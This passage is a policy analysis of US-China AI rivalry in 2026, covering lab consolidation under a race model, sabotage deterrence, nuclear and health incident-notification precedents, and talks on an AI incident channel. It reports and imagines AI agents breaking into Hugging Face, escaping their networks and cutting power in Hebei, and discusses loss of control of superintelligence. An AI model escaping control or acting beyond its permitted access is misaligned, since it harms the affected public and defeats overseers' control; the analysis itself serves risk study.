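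Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Two days later, the tabloid published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quoted Chinese analysts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate shared the aim of containing China. One analyst, Ma Jihua, said that all the companies wanted others to slow down "while they keep running". The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was milder but also complained of "fear-mongering".

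Global Times is usually harsher than Chinese officials, and Amodei's essay was easy to criticize because it combined a slowdown for American companies with measures designed to slow China more. Its reaction is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would see an American slowdown without new chip restrictions.

American leaders were just as quick to see safety measures as helping their rival. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump said he had dropped the first draft of his June executive order because it "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China. In September he answered calls to slow down with "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge.

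Washington also suspects China of closing the gap by copying. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported.

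Either government would struggle to persuade the other that it had consolidated only for safety. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, describes two obstacles. A promise that would be damaging to break today may seem much less so once AI has made a country far more powerful, and the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. Consolidation makes the second obstacle worse, because the rival has to rely on fewer people to keep the promise.

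On the other hand, Beijing may already assume that American companies work for the state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. If that is still the usual view, Beijing would learn less from a formal US government takeover of AI companies.

### Whether the rival would speed up

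American companies could not speed up much by spending more in response to a takeover in China, because they already spend as much as investors will give them and have to wait for chips and electricity. But the government could remove obstacles such as the 30-day review before release, and companies could cut short their own testing. Trump's explanation for dropping the May draft suggests that cutting review and testing is the more likely response. It would also be more harmful, because testing makes an accident less likely.

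Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, so Beijing's options after an American takeover would be to pool the chips it has, spend more on making its own, and copy and smuggle more. Most of these would take a year or longer to have much effect.

Some evidence suggests that alarm about a rival does not lead a government to race faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was in an all-out race would be unlikely to do that. The nearest precedent for consolidation in one country is China's campaign against its technology companies from 2020, which most American observers seem to have regarded as a mistake that hurt China, not as a threat to match.

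The rival might also benefit without doing anything. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful, Reuters reported in The Straits Times. If Washington restricted American models further after a disaster, more customers would probably switch to Chinese ones.

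### The race model

The claim that speed costs safety has a simple mathematical form. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has these parts:

- **Capability (c)** is a team's skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ (mu). When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.
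- **Safety (s)** is each team's choice, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- **The winner** is the team with the highest score, c − s. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

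If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams will choose a safety level of μ/(e × n), or complete safety if that value exceeds 1. When safety is incomplete, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n).

If two teams are both completely safe, and μ and e both equal 1, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected value to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team then has reason to cut its safety too. This continues until both have reached 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50 per cent and each team's expected value is 0.25, half what it was at the start. Neither cuts further, because going to 0.4 alone would lower its expected value to 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24.

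Halving the enmity makes a rival's success worth 0.5 to each team. Two completely safe teams then each have an expected payoff of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would have an expected payoff of about 0.74, so neither team cuts its safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

### What consolidation does to the variables

Suppose there are two equally matched laboratories in each country, that μ is 1, and that enmity starts at 0.5. If consolidation merges a country's two laboratories into one, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

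| Who consolidates | Teams | Enmity stays at 0.5 | Enmity rises to 0.8 | Enmity rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 50% | 69% | 75% |
| One country | 3 | 33% | 58% | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 0% | 38% | 50% |

Merging one country's laboratories makes the race safer if nothing else changes. But if the merger alarms the other country enough to raise enmity above two-thirds, the race becomes more dangerous than before. If both countries merge their laboratories, enmity can double before the risk returns to 50 per cent.

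Consolidation might also increase the number of teams. If Beijing built a state laboratory and left the private ones in place, there would be five teams, and the risk would be 60 per cent even if enmity stayed at its original level.

Secrecy also affects the risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Real laboratories know at least something about their own, so it is more useful to compare a race where capabilities are public with one where each team knows only its own. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent if capabilities are public and 56 per cent if they are private. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the risk is 42 per cent if they are public and 33 per cent if they are private. A takeover that hid a laboratory's progress could therefore either raise or lower the risk.

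The size of the leader's advantage may matter most. In a model where the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, because the team behind could overtake only by giving up more safety than winning is worth to it. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the risk is 20 per cent. If China pooled its chips and cut the American lead to 0.2, the risk would rise to 60 per cent. If a Chinese takeover slowed the industry down and the lead grew to 0.5, the risk would fall to zero.

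The best argument for consolidation in the leading country is that it could slow the race. Competing companies speed it up because each has strong incentives to deploy quickly, while one project with a clear lead would have less need to hurry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a version of this argument for a single project led by the United States and its allies. The argument holds only if the project's longer lead reduces the pressure to hurry by more than the hostility it provokes in Beijing increases it.

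The model leaves out governments and countries, and it assumes that every team dislikes every other equally and that there is only one winner. It also assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are, which real developers don't. A blackout could frighten real developers into being more cautious than before. The percentages are useful for seeing the direction of each change's effect, but not as forecasts.

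### Katzke and Futerman's trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing defeats itself. Americans who want to race assume that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly everything, would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions hold, a race brings three dangers. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished. The winner might lose control of a system that is, by assumption, stronger than any army. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own country's democracy.

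The paper concludes that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In its example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The paper's table can also be read the opposite way round, but only this reading fits its argument. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too.

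Katzke and Futerman also describe a government on the verge of building superintelligence. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If it had put the Chinese chance at only 5 per cent, it would have waited. News that Beijing had taken over China's laboratories could then raise its estimate to 20 per cent and lead it to race, although the danger of losing control had not changed. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton was far more cautious in the Second World War, accepting no more than a three in a million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

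The payoffs depend on whether leaders believe in the danger. The Straits Times reported that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating it. If a leader thinks that racing while the rival holds back is worth 12 and mutual restraint is worth 10, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, and trusting the rival would not change that. A deadly incident would probably do more than any argument to change such a leader's mind.

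China would also have difficulty telling a takeover meant for safety from one meant to speed up development. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. But American companies now build data centres of that size for ordinary commercial models. If Washington took them over after a blackout, Chinese satellite images would show the same buildings using the same electricity, whether officials had stopped the training runs or started bigger ones.

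### Sabotage as an alternative to speed

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a frightened rival to attack a project rather than try to outrun it. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any government that tries for sole control of superintelligence should expect others to disable its project first. They describe a ladder of increasingly drastic steps:

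1. Spying on the developer's messages, staff and buildings
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. Missile or other physical strikes on those sites
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI

On this view, consolidation in only one country is dangerous because it invites attack. A single national project is also easier to attack, since it has fewer sites than five companies. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack already exists and can keep the peace if both sides manage it carefully. They want each side to make clear what would provoke it, build large data centres far from cities, and help the other tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

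Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat is credible. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, they think leaders might take risks like those of the Cuban missile crisis. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), two of the same three philosophers see some value in deterrence but expect it to delay AI rather than stop it. If developers learned to block cyberattacks, only missiles would be left, and the standoff would become much more dangerous.

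The nuclear comparison is also weak because it depends on the loser being able to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that in a nuclear standoff, striking first makes sense only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of the strike, π is the chance that it disarms the enemy and D is the damage from retaliation. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth more than about 122 when the strike works nine times in ten, and more than 9,100 when it works one time in ten. Fear of retaliation therefore keeps both sides waiting. The paper assumes that the loser of a race to human-level AI can't retaliate, so waiting doesn't protect either side. In Hendrycks and colleagues' account, the rival acts before the project is finished, which avoids part of this problem but puts leaders under pressure to act early and on poor evidence.

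MAIM would be especially awkward after an accident, because the accident could be mistaken for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert sabotage partly because training runs are unpredictable, so a damaged run can look like bad luck. If both governments had adopted the strategy, Chinese investigators of the Hebei blackout would have to consider whether an American agency had tampered with the model, and they could not easily rule it out.

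### The Chinese centralisation in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, gives the best-known account of China consolidating in order to race. In it, China falls behind in 2026 for lack of computing power and responds by sending all the new chips it can make or smuggle to one giant site, the Centralized Development Zone. The site comes to hold 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, about as much as one top American company. Meanwhile, the leading American developer, OpenBrain, is in "twin arms races" against China and its American competitors.

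In the scenario, China consolidates because it is losing the race, not because of an accident. Under the race model, pooling its chips shrinks the American lead and leaves the leader less room for safety. Consolidation can also help. In one of the scenario's two endings, the American government moves the trailing companies' computing power to the leading one, which extends the lead enough to allow a slowdown.

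Forecasters at the company FutureSearch found the scenario far-fetched when they studied it, but a year later they thought many of its specific predictions were close to what had happened. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the scenario's creators, slightly shortened their forecasts of when AI will automate coding.

China has no publicly known equivalent of the Centralized Development Zone. Its chips are spread over many sites and operators. The national computing network lets some of those sites share ordinary jobs, but training one model across all of them would be much harder. To copy the scenario, Beijing would have to build a huge new site and fill it with chips that private companies want for themselves, which would probably give Washington many months' notice.

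### Whether Beijing is in the same race

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who says the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they gain from being seen as a national necessity. China's own plans, such as the "AI+" initiative, emphasise adoption.

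If this is right, a Chinese takeover of AI companies would most likely be meant to protect order and public safety, and the main danger would be Americans mistaking it for an attempt to speed up AI development. Rendall and colleagues warn that this mistake could be self-fulfilling, since China may feel forced to race if the United States behaves as though China already is.

But adoption and the pursuit of superintelligence can go together. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project in Wuhan that grew out of a 2021 proposal by Beijing scientists to reach human-level AI by adding agents that learn from the physical world to large models. On that theory, putting AI into factories and streets is a way of building stronger AI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute and Huawei are among those involved, and a nationwide rollout is planned. Some Chinese companies also have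 bigger ambitions than the official plans. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as a goal in September 2025.

Public evidence is not enough to establish what Xi intends, but it suggests that he has less reason than an American president to respond to a rival's consolidation by speeding up AI development. He would have more reason to do so if an American takeover came with tighter chip controls, which would also threaten China's AI adoption plans.

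### An incident in the other country, or a hidden one

In the cases discussed so far, the country that consolidates is the one that suffered the incident. Its rival would see both the disaster and the response, and could learn from the disaster, but leaders are good at explaining why a foreign accident could not happen at home. After Chernobyl, the American nuclear industry stressed that Soviet reactors lacked the containment buildings that American ones had. Officials in Washington could likewise treat a blackout in Hebei as proof that Chinese companies are careless. They might even use it as a reason to go faster, arguing that the more careful country ought to win.

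An incident that crossed borders would be harder to dismiss. If a Chinese company's agent shut down a power grid in Texas, American officials would first have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relays a warning from the technology policy expert Chris Meserole that if a country's military AI caused an accident that others took for aggression, it would be exceedingly difficult to calm the situation. Tensions would be easier to calm after an incident with a civilian agent, because Beijing could blame the company and hand over its logs. If Beijing refused, the United States would probably consolidate control of its frontier AI as if under attack, and China would then expect retaliation and do the same.

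An incident that is kept secret could do the most to speed up the race. Suppose an AI agent escapes in Beijing, engineers stop it in time, and the leadership hides the incident but puts every laboratory under state supervision. American intelligence would see researchers drop out of sight and releases stop, without knowing about the accident. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that their governments were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. He was right, but an American analyst who reasoned the same way about Beijing would be wrong, because the secrecy would be hiding an accident.

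Near misses are the easiest incidents for governments and companies to hide, so this case is plausible. Secrecy would also keep other countries from learning the technical lesson. While Chinese engineers were fixing the flaw that had let their agent escape, American engineers could be training a model with the same flaw.

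## Whether warnings and agreements could slow the race

A warning helps only if the other side has some reason to believe it. If an American analyst mistook a hidden Chinese accident for a secret crash programme, Beijing could call to correct the mistake, but officials who were hiding such a programme would make the same call.

After an incident, a government could offer its rival four things, which differ mainly in how much the rival must take on trust.

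| | What one government gives the other | What the receiver must take on trust | Between the US and China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Word that something has happened | That nothing worse is going on | Both have agreed to a channel but published no rules for it |
| Explanation | The cause, and whether anyone intended it | Nearly everything | No public arrangement |
| Verification | Means of checking, such as logs or inspections | Little | No public arrangement |
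| Joint restraint | A promise to stop or limit some work | That the rival has stopped too | Pledges about human control of weapons |

### Nuclear accidents

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon had to make every effort to disarm or destroy it. Each side also had to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems if they could create a similar risk, and give notice of missile tests that would go beyond its territory in the other's direction.

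Neither Washington nor Moscow was quick to report its own errors. On 9 November 1979 a training program made American computers show a massive Soviet missile attack. Moscow seems to have learned of the false alarm from the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to President Carter. In September 1983 Soviet satellites falsely detected American missiles, and the outside world heard about it only in the 1990s. Moscow was quicker in October 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev sent President Reagan a message within about a day of an explosion that crippled a Soviet missile submarine near Bermuda. Chernobyl had happened that April, and the American navy would probably have found the submarine anyway.

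Launch notices have lasted much better. In November 2024, with relations at their worst in decades, Russia sent Washington an automatic warning about half an hour before it fired a new type of missile at Ukraine. China, which never joined the 1971 agreement, told the United States in advance about a long-range missile test over the Pacific that September. A government gives up almost nothing by sending such a notice, whereas reporting an accident means admitting a fault. An AI channel that carried routine messages every week, such as notice of large cyber exercises with AI agents, would at least be staffed and working when an accident happened.

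### Chernobyl and SARS

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. The convention requires a country to give notice of an accident that may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. The country must also report the time, place, likely cause, size of the release and weather, so that its neighbours can work out where the material will spread.

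In March 2011 Japan contacted the International Atomic Energy Agency on the day a tsunami struck its Fukushima plant. Within a week the agency's head flew to Tokyo to ask for better information. A harder test came in autumn 2017, when monitors across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium. A 2019 study pointed to Mayak, a Russian nuclear site. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no government has admitted responsibility. The levels were harmless, so a government could also argue that the convention did not apply.

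The International Health Regulations of 2005, which governments revised after SARS, have a better trigger for reporting. A country has 48 hours to assess whether an event has a serious impact on public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread abroad, or could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the country must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours, even if nobody has died. For an AI incident, governments could assess whether the system acted outside its permitted network, whether its developer can explain why, whether copies could be abroad, and whether another country might mistake the incident for an attack. These criteria would cover the contained escapes that domestic reporting rules mostly miss.

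The regulations also let the WHO act on reports from other sources and ask a government to confirm them within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff saw Wuhan's public notice about pneumonia cases. They asked Beijing for details on 1 January and got them on 3 January. The WHO could not penalize China for the delay or for what its answer left out.

Honest reporting can also hurt the country that does it. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 soon after they found it, and within days dozens of countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. A government deciding whether to report an escaped agent would expect a similar response, perhaps a ban on its companies' models.

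### The balloon and the unanswered call

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined. Its defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Regular contact between senior commanders resumed only after President Biden and Xi met that November.

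The telephone line worked, but the two governments disagreed about its purpose. American officials want crisis calls most when relations are bad, while Beijing has tended to treat military contact as a reward for a rival's good behavior. Some Chinese strategists also compare hotlines to a seat belt that encourages reckless driving, because they believe American ships and aircraft would come closer to China if a crisis were easier to manage. In an AI accident, China might be the country that needed help, but a duty officer in Beijing would still want permission from superiors before answering.

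### The talks of 2026

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems, so each has to trust the other to keep its promise.

The Trump administration began with less agreement with China. According to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, neither side's account of the May 2026 summit in Beijing explicitly mentioned the contest over technology. The two sides disagreed about distillation in July talks, Reuters reported.

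On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent described the proposed system as a communication channel and that the American side kept chip export controls off the agenda. Xinhua's account of the talks did not address the proposal.

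A near miss may have contributed to the talks. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, relays a CNN report from 18 September about an American intelligence analyst who had used an AI chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship. According to the chatbot's report, the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The commentary infers the link to the talks from the dates, and neither government has confirmed it.

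On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They announced these in almost the same words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints side by side. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

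Neither announcement defined an incident. According to Huxiu, the main unsettled question was who decides that a threat is serious, and whether each side can set its own threshold. China had not clearly named anyone to run its end of the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A week earlier, Bessent had said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

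Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent's claim that both agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for lasting human control, and does not mention the military pledge. Beijing may have left it out, but an American commander could not safely rely on a promise that only one side has published.

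The United States briefed Britain but not China on the December cryptography findings, which shows how narrow the channel for warnings is. American officials had little reason to warn Beijing, because a mathematical discovery is not obviously an "incident" and early notice might have helped China's hackers.

### Whether Beijing means it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is the best collection of evidence for Chinese willingness to slow the race. Its main evidence is Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, in which he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". The memo also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in 2025 about "reckless competition among countries", and a 2023 speech in which China's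 UN ambassador said humans should be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

MIRI wants an international halt to advanced AI, so it has reason to look for willing partners, and a list of promising statements leaves out the unpromising ones. Several of the people it quotes, such as Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao, are scientists who seem to genuinely fear superintelligence but do not decide policy.

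Sceptics can say that Beijing gives up nothing by making the speeches and wins friends with them. China usually asks for rules under the United Nations, where it has many allies and Washington is often isolated. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China would like to host in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), released the same day, has thirteen points, and most concern development, infrastructure and help for poorer countries. It mentions sharing threat information and building emergency response mechanisms in only part of one sentence. An organisation built on that plan would spread Chinese technology and standards even if it never handled an accident.

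Two pieces of evidence for Beijing's concern about AI are harder to dismiss as diplomacy. Xi had used nearly the same words about monitoring, warning and emergency response to the Politburo in April 2025, when he had no foreign audience to please. In September, Chinese negotiators discussed incidents even though the Americans had excluded chip controls, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen. They did so less than two weeks after the American accusations of distillation. But the same summit extended a trade truce, so concern about AI was not Beijing's only motive.

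DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford forum, includes one contributor's explanation that is more convincing than sincerity or theatre. Beijing fears that American companies will develop powerful hacking agents, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed, so it has a selfish reason to want a crisis protocol. It also sees agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it will push their development. If this is right, China probably means its offers to exchange warnings but not its offers to slow down. Foreign Minister Wang Yi's summary of the September agreement is consistent with this. According to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), he spoke of preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which sounds more like a worry about criminals and foreign powers than about accidents in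 Chinese laboratories.

Beijing could show good faith most clearly by reporting a Chinese near miss that nobody abroad had noticed, but no such report is public.

### Whether Washington means it

Chinese officials have at least as much reason for doubt. When Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might threaten America's lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres. On the day of the meeting, Trump opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent maintains that competition does not affect the safety agreement, but he also said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese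 models. That gives Beijing reason to suspect that any American safety proposal is meant to preserve that lead.

American promises can also lapse when a new president takes office. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance, and it left the WHO in January 2026. The AI channel rests on an understanding between Xi and Trump, whose term ends in January 2029. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes Trump telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

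Federal law sets no general deadline for AI developers to report incidents, so the US government may not know about one in time to warn China. Beijing could then mistake its silence for concealment.

### A first message from Beijing

Return to the Hebei blackout and suppose that engineers have found traces of the agent on machines rented from an American cloud company in Oregon. It is ten at night in Beijing and nine in the morning in Washington. A useful first message would contain:

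1. **The event.** An agent that a civilian company was testing left its network at about six and cut the power in Hebei.
2. **The unknowns.** Nobody yet knows how many copies exist or whether any are still running.
3. **How to find it.** The message lists network addresses, stolen account names and digital fingerprints of the agent's files.
4. **China's own actions.** Officials have shut down the servers in Inner Mongolia and have not changed the armed forces' alert level.
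5. **A request.** Washington should isolate the Oregon machines, keep their logs and not strike back at Chinese addresses.
6. **The next contact.** A named officer will call again at midnight, even without news.

The list of addresses would do the most to make the rest of the message believable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose American officials begin with a 30 per cent suspicion that China attacked on purpose, using the agent as cover. If an innocent government would send an assurance without addresses 95 per cent of the time and a guilty one 90 per cent, receiving that assurance would lower the suspicion only to 29 per cent. If an innocent government would send accurate addresses 60 per cent of the time and a guilty one 5 per cent, receiving them would lower it to about 3 per cent. American engineers could check the addresses within minutes, and a government in the middle of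 an attack would not want to reveal them. The list would be worth much less a day later, when an attacker might have finished with those machines.

Beijing would still have reasons to hold the message back. The Chinese public would not yet know that AI was involved. The fingerprints would show American spies which developer to watch, and Washington could cite the admission to justify more chip controls. State security officers might object that the Americans had caused the blackout and would learn from the message how much China knew.

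If the agent had come from San Francisco and reached a Chinese cloud, Washington would have different reasons to hesitate before warning Beijing. Chinese hackers could use a description of how the agent broke into an American power company to break into other utilities. The developer's lawyers would worry about lawsuits, and its engineers would worry about export law if they spoke directly to Chinese counterparts. Politicians could ask why the White House had told Beijing before it told Congress.

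Most of these objections apply to the admission of fault and the account of the break-in. A government unwilling to send the whole message could still send the addresses, the request and the time of the next call.

### From warnings to restraint

Warnings like this could stop an accident from speeding up AI development, by giving the rival's leaders an explanation for it other than a secret project. They would not slow development, because that would require both countries to hold back, which is much harder to check.

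If both governments agreed to halt large training runs for 30 days after the blackout, and both complied, the American lead of about three months would stay roughly the same. If only the Americans complied, Chinese developers could close about a third of the gap. If only the Chinese complied, it would grow to about four months. Each side would therefore want proof that the other had stopped, which satellite photographs of data centres cannot provide. In 1972 Washington and Moscow could freeze their numbers of missile launchers because satellites could count silos. Verifying a halt in AI training would require inspectors inside the data centres, and neither government has publicly offered to let them in.

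Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks are what the channel between America and China most obviously lacks, and both countries belong to the G20. Both also signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI summit in 2023, which recognised that AI's risks cross borders but imposed no obligations. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could insist on weakening the text before agreeing to it.

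Trump and Xi are due to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could settle something much smaller there, such as who answers the phone in each capital and how often the two offices test the line.
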